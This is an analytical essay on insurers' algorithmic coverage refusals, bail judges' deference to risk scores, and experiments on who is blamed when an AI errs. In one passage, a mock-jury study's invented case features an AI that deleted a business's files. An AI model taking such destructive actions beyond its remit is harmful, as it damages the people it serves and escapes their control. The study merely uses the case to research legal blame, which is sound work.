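The share of refusals that appeals correct is the share appealed multiplied by the share of appeals won. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), the class action against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90 percent of appealed refusals were reversed but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of those refusals and won more than 80 percent of the appeals.

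| Source of the rates | Appealed (a) | Reversed (r) | Corrected (a·r) | Share of refusals that could have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint against UnitedHealth | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 9.6% to 97.6% |

Appeals reveal little about the refusals nobody appealed, so the last column gives ranges. The lower figures apply if all of those refusals were right, and the upper figures apply if all of them were wrong. Headlines about a "90 percent error rate" wrongly treat the appealed cases as a random sample. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a relative with time to fight. Dolores Millam's daughter, for example, made about 100 phone calls after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her mother's nursing home in 2020.

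Even the ranges in the table depend on appeals reaching the right result. Millam lost her first two appeals before a judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to pay in full, by which time the bill was almost $40,000.

The 0.2 percent figure is also doubtful. STAT reports that Medicare Advantage members filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals in 2022 against decisions to end rehabilitation care. If those were 0.2 percent of all such decisions, insurers would have ended care more than 113 million times in a program with about 30 million members. The 12 percent figure is a more plausible guide, though it covers a different kind of refusal.

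Even at that rate, appeals give the insurer little financial reason to avoid wrong refusals because, as under WISeR, a reversal only takes away what the refusal saved. If wrong refusals are appealed and reversed at the 2023 rates, they would keep saving the insurer money until the penalty for each reversed refusal reached about nine times the cost of the care.

Winning an appeal may gain a patient only a few more days of coverage. A former case manager told STAT that her supervisor had her request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that naviHealth could start another review. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery in 2022, won two appeals and lost the third. The day after he went home, he was back in the hospital with bacterial meningitis, and he spent three weeks there recovering. naviHealth says it may deny coverage again because an obstacle to the patient going home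 has been removed, or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

A naviHealth supervisor showed staff that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first months of 2023, and Lynch said her manager told her that her patients appealed too often. A case manager could have reduced appeals by supporting longer stays, but that would have made her other target harder to meet. Managers instead asked staff to find out why patients were appealing. One former case manager refused because the question felt "almost like a threat". naviHealth said it asked in order to improve its services.

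In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees also met to discuss using machine learning to identify refusals that patients were likely to appeal. In emails, they described the aim as making the correct decision early. The Senate subcommittee suspected that the company wanted to fix mainly the refusals that patients would appeal. A tool used this way would make the appeal figures look better without helping patients who were unlikely to appeal.

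### Cigna's bulk refusals

Another insurer, Cigna, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to the complaint, as Potter describes it, the system let Cigna's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is fighting the case.

At that speed, a doctor could sign 3,600 refusals in an hour without opening a file. If the allegation is true, Cigna's doctors approved refusals without verifying them. naviHealth's case managers did visit or phone patients, but they were short of time too. One, whose list had grown from 27 patients to 40 in a recent week, told STAT that it was impossible to process everything correctly. More time per case would have helped case managers find errors, but the target would still have discouraged them from requesting more days of care.

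### The Lokken case and the rules since 2024

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* began in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for his care for nearly a year until he died. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the breach-of-contract claims continue (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). According to UnitedHealth's plan documents, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, but the plaintiffs allege that an algorithm made them. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that the algorithm was inaccurate.

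The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) may settle some of the factual disputes. In March, the court told UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend coverage. UnitedHealth must also produce documents about the tool's purpose and the company's internal AI review board, but not the tool's data or source code. UnitedHealth objected that some of the requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, a question the court left for later.

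In August, the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argued that members had overpaid because their premiums were supposed to cover a review by clinicians. On September 1, the court let UnitedHealth add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with regulators. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) also told the parties to propose new deadlines. The earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for class-action status and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Humana faces a similar suit.

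Stricter Medicare rules took effect in January 2024. Insurers must judge medical need from each patient's circumstances, and may use their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. CMS told STAT that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care, and that a clinician must reassess the patient first. In October 2024, the Senate subcommittee asked CMS to go further and ensure that predictive tools do not unduly influence human reviewers. Senators have since written to UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS about two newer inspector general reports on refusals of care, according to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal and Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*).

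A rule about the basis for a decision leaves the pressure on the person who makes it. A case manager can reassess every patient and still know that each extra day a patient stays counts against her. Insurers could remove that pressure without hiring anyone. They could drop length-of-stay targets for individual staff and judge staff on whether independent clinicians agree with a random sample of their decisions.

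## Bail judges and risk scores: recommendations as protection from blame

American bail judges often answer to voters, whereas UnitedHealth's case managers answered to a supervisor when they departed from a prediction. In many courts, judges see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial, often with a recommendation attached. They can overrule the recommendation, but if they release someone against it and that person commits a crime, they have to defend the decision alone. Following the recommendation gives them some cover against blame.

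Most of these tools are checklists. Their designers used statistics on past cases to choose the questions and the points for each answer, but the finished tool is a fixed rule that anyone could apply by hand.

### An error everyone can see and one nobody can

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge may release the defendant without payment or set money bail, which keeps people in jail if they cannot pay. Some judges can also order detention outright. The law requires judges to impose the mildest conditions that will bring the defendant back to court and protect the public.

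In August 2018, Keith White faced drug, gun and traffic charges in Fayette County, Kentucky. As McKay (2025) recounts in *Who decides?*, the judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and detained people are more likely to plead guilty.

A bail judge can err by releasing someone who then robs a person, or by detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble and come back to court. The first mistake leaves a victim, a police report and perhaps a news story with the judge's name in it. Nobody finds out about the second, because the defendant never had the chance to show how they would have behaved. Twenty-nine states elect their trial judges, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), and voters who punish only the visible mistake give judges a reason to jail too many people.

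For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts. One described the "worst nightmare" of setting a low bond for someone who then hurts another person. Esthappan found no comparable public blame for judges who were too harsh on low-risk defendants.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

The best evidence on whether recommendations protect judges from blame comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a study of bail decisions in Kentucky. A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant and filled in a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer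 phoned a judge, without the defendant on the call, and described the defendant and the alleged offense. The judge could also hear the risk level, but not the points, and decided within a few minutes.

Starting June 8, 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk cases. The checklist stayed the same, so judges learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, but they now knew that the legislature favored release. A judge could overrule the recommendation just by giving the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

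The legislature was asking for a big change. About 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had released only 32 percent without money bail. A recommendation that matched the judges' earlier habits would have covered only scores below 4. The checklist could only rank defendants by risk. The legislature decided how many of them should go home by setting the cut-off at 14.

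### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Courts usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one changed judges' behavior. Kentucky had scores before it had recommendations. Albright made two comparisons using more than 130,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

The first method, differences-in-differences, compares the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases. Anything that made judges more lenient toward everybody that summer, such as overcrowded jails, would affect both groups and cancel out. Albright also removed offenses for which police were to issue citations instead of making arrests under the same law, since the mix of defendants would otherwise have changed. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31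 percent.

The second method compares only defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is nearly as risky as someone with 14, but only the first gets a recommendation for leniency. The judge also hears "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second, and people with 14 points are more likely to have a felony conviction. Those differences already existed before June 2011, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in leniency from the later one.

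| Cut-off between risk levels | Gap in leniency before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (only moderate gets the recommendation) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (both get the recommendation) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges released about 16 percent of defendants with 14 points without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of around 40 percent.

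This still slightly overstates the recommendation's effect, because the law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional. Some judges may have reacted to hearing the level for the first time. The second row of the table shows how common that was. The recommendation is the same on both sides of the cut-off between low and moderate risk, so the gap there reflects only the effect of hearing "low" instead of "moderate". Before the law, this gap was 80 percent as large as afterwards (7.9 ÷ 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases.

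Some of the 6.2 points may come from the other 20 percent of cases. Albright calculates that hearing "moderate" instead of "high" could add at most 8.1 points, so a fifth of cases could contribute at most 1.6. The recommendation alone therefore accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, which makes lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common among these marginal cases.

A simpler test gives a similar answer. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanor charge and had a score of zero, with no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. Any judge could tell without a checklist that they were low-risk, yet before the law judges released only 66 percent of them without money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 points. The judges can hardly have learned anything from the words "low risk", so the recommendation must have changed something other than their predictions.

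The main weakness of these results is that Albright had less than three months of comparable data from before the law, because the state had revised the checklist in March 2011. The estimates for that period are therefore noisier. But the rise appears at every score from 0 to 13, and there is no sign of it among high-risk defendants.

### How cover changes the decision

Albright explains the effect with a model in which judges care only about damage to their reputations. In simplified notation, the judge sets money bail if

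p × B > j × D

- p is the chance that the defendant will miss court or face a new arrest if released without money bail.
- B is the blame the judge expects if that happens.
- j is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail.
- D is what it costs the judge to have detained someone.

Misconduct by someone who paid bail costs the judge nothing in this model, because the public can see that the judge was tough.

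Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 10, j is one half and D is 2. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10 percent. If a recommendation to release halves the blame to 5, the threshold rises to 20 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent chance now avoids money bail, although the judge's opinion of that defendant has not changed. If recommendations affected only predictions, they should not have changed bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already had the predictions.

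Recommendations can also make judges harsher. A recommendation to detain makes a judge easier to blame for leniency, because the judge was warned. If the recommendation doubles B to 20, the threshold drops to 5 percent, and the judge now sets money bail for someone with a 7 percent chance of misconduct who would otherwise have gone home. Albright cites Milwaukee, where the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

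Other research that Albright cites also suggests that recommendations influence decisions in both directions. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement stopped recommending release for some detainees, its release rate fell by half, although the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time. An older study of sentencing guidelines found that officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and judges' sentences moved toward the wrong number. This is stronger evidence of over-delegation than anything in the Kentucky data, because anyone who redid the calculation correctly would have caught the error.

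The Kentucky results are consistent with judges using the recommendation as protection from blame, but Albright did not observe their motives. The recommendation came from a state law, and some judges may have followed it because they believed they should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have disliked having to give a reason, even a two-word one. Either explanation would produce the same rise in leniency. In a later abstract of the paper, Albright refers more broadly to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". Whether the public blames a judge less for following a score is a separate question, because judges who merely believe it does might still follow the score to protect themselves.

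### Before an election

If protection from blame matters to judges, they should value it most when they have the most to lose. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, using bail judges who face partisan elections. Their data cover 38,953 bail hearings from November 2016 to July 2019, before 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. Those 17 had much the same cases as the other judges. In both groups, 43 percent of cases involved a felony charge, and the algorithm recommended detention in 20 percent.

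Just before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little.

The timing suggests that the judges were responding to more than the algorithm's accuracy. The tool was no better in the weeks before the vote than after it, and colleagues who were not on the ballot used the same tool at the same time. But a visible mistake could hurt a judge more when that judge was about to face voters. If scrutiny had made judges more careful, they should have become better at identifying dangerous defendants, and the misconduct figures show little sign of that.

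The misconduct result is weaker than it looks. Only one defendant in five had a recommendation to detain. If judges had detained another 10 percent of that group, and 30 percent of those people would otherwise have offended, misconduct across all cases would have fallen by 0.6 percentage points. A study of 17 judges could easily miss an effect that small. The result is good evidence that scrutiny did not greatly improve decisions, but it does not prove that the extra detentions were useless.

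Elected judges may instead have followed recommendations to detain because they wanted to look tough before an election, and used the recommendations as justification. Such judges become harsher before elections even without an algorithm. *Criminal punishment and politics* (2012), a news report on earlier research, describes sentences up to 10 percent longer in the last three months before a vote than at the start of a judge's term. If elections explain the judges' decisions, the algorithm still influenced which defendants went to jail, but the pressure to jail more of them came from the election.

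### Most judges overrule the score badly

Encouraging judges to use their own judgment may not be a good remedy for excessive deference. An earlier study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), found that most judges made worse decisions when they did so.

One study examined 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age and criminal record, and its scores predict misconduct almost as well as those of a more sophisticated machine-learning model. The judges overruled 12 percent of the tool's recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

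It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right, because nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues used the court's rotating shifts, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random. Some judges released almost everyone, so their cases show roughly how often all defendants would have offended if released. From this, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge did not look unskilled just for releasing more people.

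About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had chosen defendants at random, though the margin of error is wide. About 15.9 percent of released defendants missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. The difference is within the margin of error, but if the judges had been good at spotting risky defendants, releasing everyone should have led to a clearly higher rate.

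Judges may care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with misconduct weighted by its cost to society. Even then, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also found that after a judge had heard a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offense, less skilled judges detained more low-risk defendants unrelated to that case, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. This could be ordinary overreaction to a vivid event, but judges worried about bad publicity would also act this way.

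The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. These skilled judges overruled it about as often as the less skilled judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, none of which the score includes. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were less likely to be among the skilled judges.

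These results strongly support more deference in that city, but not necessarily elsewhere. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyzed a trial that gave a judge risk scores and recommendations in randomly selected cases. They found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have produced worse decisions. A court would have to test its own tool and judges before deciding which to trust.

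The two studies by Angelova and colleagues are compatible, since judges may defer too little in general and still defer for the wrong reason before an election. But the high override rate counts against a simple explanation based on blame. Judges could have pointed to the recommendation to justify detaining high-risk defendants, yet they overrode it more than half the time. Some of those defendants got out only after paying bail, which may have given the judge a little protection, but many judges evidently care about more than avoiding blame.

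### Scores that judges ignore or cite selectively

Protection from blame has no effect on judges who do not want it. Stevenson and Doleac found that Kentucky's law had much less effect on the jails than its supporters had hoped. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by only four, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two thirds of the time. Some judges almost never released anyone without money bail, while others released more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without it.

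This is consistent with Albright's result. Albright measured whether the judge's first decision required money, while Stevenson and Doleac measured whether the defendant got out. Many people had already been getting out by paying, so dropping the payment saved them money but did not change whether they were released. The recommendation changed many decisions, but even after a 15-point rise from 31 percent, judges still demanded money from more than half of the people who were supposed to be released without it under the law.

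Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail, but the share who avoided incarceration fell from 34 to 33 percent. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research on risk assessment in the courts, concludes that such tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. New Jersey is an exception. Its jail population fell sharply after a broad bail reform that included risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the governor appoints New Jersey's judges, and that both governors in those years supported the reform. Judges there therefore had less to fear from being lenient, but the state made so many other changes at the same time that the drop can't be attributed to the scores alone.

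Judges told Esthappan that they used scores when it suited them. All four courts had statistical tools with inputs chosen by analysts, not newer machine-learning tools. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and one judge said he often received the reports as the case was being called. Another, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, wanted to know why a defendant had a high score before deciding whether to agree with it. But he found the scores most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to go through the file, which was also when he was least likely to check them.

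Political pressure led judges to use the scores selectively in a different way. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do", such as releasing the accused. He was using the score as cover for leniency, and apparently knew what he wanted to do before he mentioned it. Judges opened many hearings by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When they disagreed with a score, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief reason.

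Some of those disagreements were sensible. Judge Garcia refused to impose strict conditions on a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, whose high score came from a long criminal record. She also detained a low-scoring defendant accused of a violent felony involving a high-capacity magazine, because the tool did not take weapons into account. Interviews cannot show how often judges get such cases right, and the results from the mid-Atlantic city suggest that many judges overestimate how often they do. But the interviews do show that a judge can cite the algorithm in public without having delegated anything to it.

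### What over-delegation would mean here

How often judges follow recommendations is a poor measure of over-delegation. After the Kentucky law, more people with a misdemeanor charge and no record were released without having to pay bail. Judges already knew that these people were low-risk, so it hardly matters whether they had checked the score. If protection from blame persuaded judges to release people they had been afraid to release, it corrected an existing bias. Stevenson and Doleac suggest using scores to give political cover to judges who would like to be more lenient. But Albright did not measure what the released defendants did next, so the study cannot show how many of the additional lenient decisions were correct.

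A judge over-delegates by following a recommendation despite good evidence that it is wrong, or by not looking for such evidence when it is easy to find. A judge might release a man who has just threatened a witness because the checklist has no question about threats. Another might jail someone whose high score comes from convictions decades ago. The first mistake harms the witness and the second harms the defendant, but the judge can point to the recommendation in both cases. The second mistake is probably more common before an election and less likely to be discovered.

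Giving judges more time to check the file would require fairly few extra hours. The mid-Atlantic court handled roughly 11,000 of these cases a year, so five more minutes on each would take about 920 hours, around half of one judge's working year. But the caseworker in Huang and colleagues' model never rejected a correct answer, while most judges in that city apparently rejected many, and more time might just give them more opportunities to do so. Extra review would be most useful where the file contains something relevant that the score leaves out and the judge has shown some skill at using it.

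Courts could also make needless detention easier to see. Where judges get similar cases more or less at random, a court can take defendants like those one judge detained and calculate how often they returned without trouble when another judge released them. It could send each judge those figures every year, along with the results of the judge's own overrides. Elected judges would still worry more about a released defendant committing a violent crime than about these figures. But they and anyone deciding whether to trust the judge or the score would have some evidence of the needless detentions that never make the news.

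## Experiments on who is blamed when an AI gets it wrong

A bail judge who follows a risk score for protection assumes that the public will blame a judge less for a wrong decision if an algorithm recommended it. Court records cannot show whether this is true, because nobody knows how much blame the same judge would have faced without the algorithm. In an experiment, researchers can describe the same mistake to two groups of people and change only who or what made the decision.

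Whether delegating to an AI reduces blame is a separate question from whether people delegate to avoid blame. An agency may buy software to save money and happen to escape blame as well, or buy it to avoid blame and be blamed anyway.

Participants in these studies usually read only a short description of an "algorithm" or an "AI", often without being told whether it followed fixed rules or learned from data. Their answers mostly reflect their general beliefs about such systems.

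### Does a machine take the blame?

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found some evidence that it does. They gave 149 people at a German university ten picture puzzles each. Every participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another participant for one group and an algorithm for the other, and the algorithm made about as many mistakes as the participants did. The experimenters picked one answer at random, and a third person got extra money only if it was right. This third person could add up to 4 euros to the decision-maker's pay or take up to 4 euros away, and set an amount in advance for each possible outcome.

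| Average reward after a wrong answer (1 unit = 10 cents) | Delegate was a person | Delegate was a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker's own answer was wrong | 7.29 | 8.53 |
| Delegate's answer was wrong | 8.26 | 12.96 |
| Benefit of having delegated | 0.97 | 4.43 |

The averages are positive because many participants rewarded even a failure. After a wrong answer, delegating to a person barely changed the reward, but delegating to a machine raised it by 44 cents, a difference that chance alone would produce about 4 times in 100. After a right answer, delegating made no significant difference in either group.

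Feier and colleagues tested each column separately and did not test whether 4.43 is reliably larger than 0.97. A rough test using their published figures indicates that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The experiment therefore suggests, but is far from proving, that a machine gives better protection from blame than a person does.

Two larger studies found no such protection. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held a public body no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person.

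Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested how following or overruling an algorithm affects the blame a judge receives. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some read that the judge had decided alone, others that an algorithm had recommended probation, and others that it had recommended prison and the judge had overruled it. In two American samples totaling about 2,800 people, the judge who followed the algorithm got about 9 percent more blame than the judge who decided alone, and the judge who overruled it got about 6 percent more. Both effects were small and disappeared in a third sample. Neither following nor overruling the algorithm made respondents less likely to vote for the judge.

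Respondents blamed the algorithm for recommending probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Some apparently thought that a judge who agreed with an algorithm had stopped using their own judgment. If real voters react like this, elected judges who follow a score before an election get no protection from blame.

### Why some people get more blame beside an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people were held more responsible for a mistake when they worked with an AI. In four experiments, about 1,800 participants in total read about a two-member team handling loan applications at a bank. An audit finds that the team has made a mistake, in most versions a serious one such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay. Participants were not told which member caused it,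 and they divided the responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

The person's share was 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI than when it was a second person. Even participants who had to imagine being the person on the team showed this effect, giving themselves 47.8 points with an AI and 40.8 with a colleague in the first experiment. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, because people see an AI as confined to its assigned role but think a person could have stepped in. In their second experiment, perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and all four experiments use bank loans, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

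Much of the conflict with Feier and colleagues' findings may arise because the slider measures shares of blame, so one member's share has to rise when the other's falls. As an invented example, suppose observers think each of two human colleagues deserves 30 units of blame, which puts the slider at 50. If an AI replaces one colleague, observers might give the remaining person only 24 units and the AI 16. The slider then moves to 60, although the person gets a fifth less blame. In the puzzle experiment, the third person set an amount of money for the decision-maker alone, so nothing had to be divided.

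*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) directly supports this explanation because it uses both kinds of measure on the same cases. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some had first read advice recommending one of the two options, written by another person or by the language model GPT-4. Then 633 evaluators could give up some of their own money to reduce the decision-maker's pay.

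| What a selfish decision-maker had been told | Average deduction, out of a possible 60 points |
|---|---|
| Advice to be selfish | 13.0 |
| No advice | 16.2 |
| Advice to be generous | 18.4 |

Following a recommendation reduced punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring better advice increased it. It made no difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI. But when the same evaluators used a slider to divide responsibility between decision-maker and adviser, they assigned more to decision-makers who had followed an AI than to those who had followed a person.

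The studies also differ in whose blame they measure. The participants who delegated their puzzles had handed over the whole task, whereas the bank employee worked alongside the AI and might have caught the mistake. A public body is responsible for both its staff and its software, so replacing one with the other gives citizens little reason to excuse it. Using AI seems most likely to protect an individual from blame when that person can point to a specific recommendation, though even that did not protect the judge in Ozer and colleagues' story.

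### Bought systems and in-house systems

Respondents in the Dutch experiment did assign a public body less responsibility when an outside developer had built the discriminating algorithm than when the body had developed it in-house.

Blaming a public body less when it bought the system is partly reasonable, since a company that builds a discriminatory system deserves some of the blame. But the public body still chooses the system and decides what to use it for and whether anyone checks the results. It may also find a bought system harder to check, because vendors can keep their data and methods secret as intellectual property. If officials know that citizens blame them less for bought systems, they have a reason to prefer those systems, even though they may be less able to inspect them.

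It is unclear whether this influences what agencies buy. Ozer and colleagues point out that governments mostly use privately developed algorithms because they cannot afford to hire enough software engineers. An agency in that position would buy its system even if the agency got all the blame. The survey also measured citizens' opinions of a case described to them. In the British exam failures, ministers had to accept responsibility within weeks even though there were separate exam bodies.

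### Do people delegate to avoid blame?

In the puzzle experiment, 41 of 73 people (56 percent) delegated to the machine and 35 of 76 (46 percent) to another person. The 10-point difference was not significant, but its margin of error is about 16 points in either direction, so the study was too small to rule out a sizable effect. Participants' estimates of their own mistakes predicted whether they delegated much better than the type of delegate did. People who thought they had done badly delegated more often, which helped the third person whose money was at stake. Participants apparently did not foresee that a machine's failure would cost them less.

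Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found a clearer preference for machines. In two experiments at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 5,639 participants faced a choice between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven children. Both lower the risk of death, and neither is obviously the right choice. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the decision without learning the outcome. The experimenters carried out one decision in ten.

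| Share who delegated | To a person | To an AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, mostly students | 6.75% | 17% |
| Second experiment, Germany and the US | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Second experiment, real donations only | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Second experiment, hypothetical donations only | 20.7% | 25.9% |

Making the donation real increased delegation to the AI and reduced delegation to people. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people use an AI to get rid of responsibility, and that they persuade themselves to trust it. Participants who could delegate a real donation to an AI rated its abilities at 2.81 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical. Participants who could delegate to a person rated AI at 2.47 whether the donation was real or hypothetical.

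That difference of 0.18 is small and has another possible explanation. Participants who could delegate a real donation to an AI had reason to think harder about what it could do, and some may have honestly concluded that it was better. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19 percent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4 and 44 percent. Participants had little basis for believing the AI was better, since they knew nothing about how it worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

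This experiment shows that many people like to be spared a difficult choice, but it can't show that they delegate to escape blame from others, because nobody in it could punish anyone. In the second experiment, 17 percent of those who found the decision very easy delegated it, compared with 41 percent of those who found it very difficult. In Huang and colleagues' model, an unpleasant choice of this kind would make deciding by hand more burdensome. A caseworker who dreads refusing a family's claim might delegate it for that reason even if her supervisor would never blame her.

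### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

An AI has no money and no legal standing, so in court someone else has to pay for the harm. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. Each participant judged two of four invented cases in three phases. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then divided it again after learning that an AI cannot legally bear fault. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could change the percentages.

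Among participants who passed the attention checks, 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One of them assigned 65 percent of the fault to an AI that had deleted a business's files and refused to blame its maker separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of their answers. In the second phase, with the AI removed from the list, they moved some of its share to the victim, the user or both in 71 of these cases (73 percent), instead of giving it all to the company. This count is generous because it includes people who just scaled up everyone's share to make the total 100 again. Without them, the victim or user got more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent), which is still a lot.

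In one case, an editor put an author's unpublished manuscript into an AI system, which leaked it. One participant assigned 10 percent of the fault to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. When dividing the fault among only the author, the company and the editor, the participant assigned them 25, 30 and 45 percent. Moving the AI's share to the company would have given 10, 55 and 35.

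Suppose the leak cost the author $100,000 and the editor has no money. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only their own share, but under joint and several liability, the author can collect both defendants' shares from the company. The author bears their own share of the loss under either rule.

| Fault of author, company and editor | Author gets under proportionate liability | Author gets under joint and several liability |
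|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% (company takes over the AI's share) | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% (participant's answer) | $30,000 | $75,000 |
| Author's loss from the shift | $25,000 | $15,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the author if the editor cannot pay, but it does not offset the extra 15 percent of fault that the participant assigned to the author. A stricter rule, contributory negligence, gives victims nothing if they are even slightly at fault. Under that rule, moving 1 percent of the AI's fault to a blameless victim would cost the victim the whole $100,000.

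Using the same percentages under both rules is reasonable because participants rarely changed theirs to get around a rule. After learning about a rule with a sharp cut-off, participants crossed the cut-off in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI.

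Real juries may behave differently, because they hear from lawyers and argue with each other, while these participants read a paragraph and answered alone. Nobody can check the results against actual verdicts, because an AI is never one of the parties to whom a real jury can assign fault.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed is usually the one nearest to the machine, and this protects the people who designed the system or decided how to use it.

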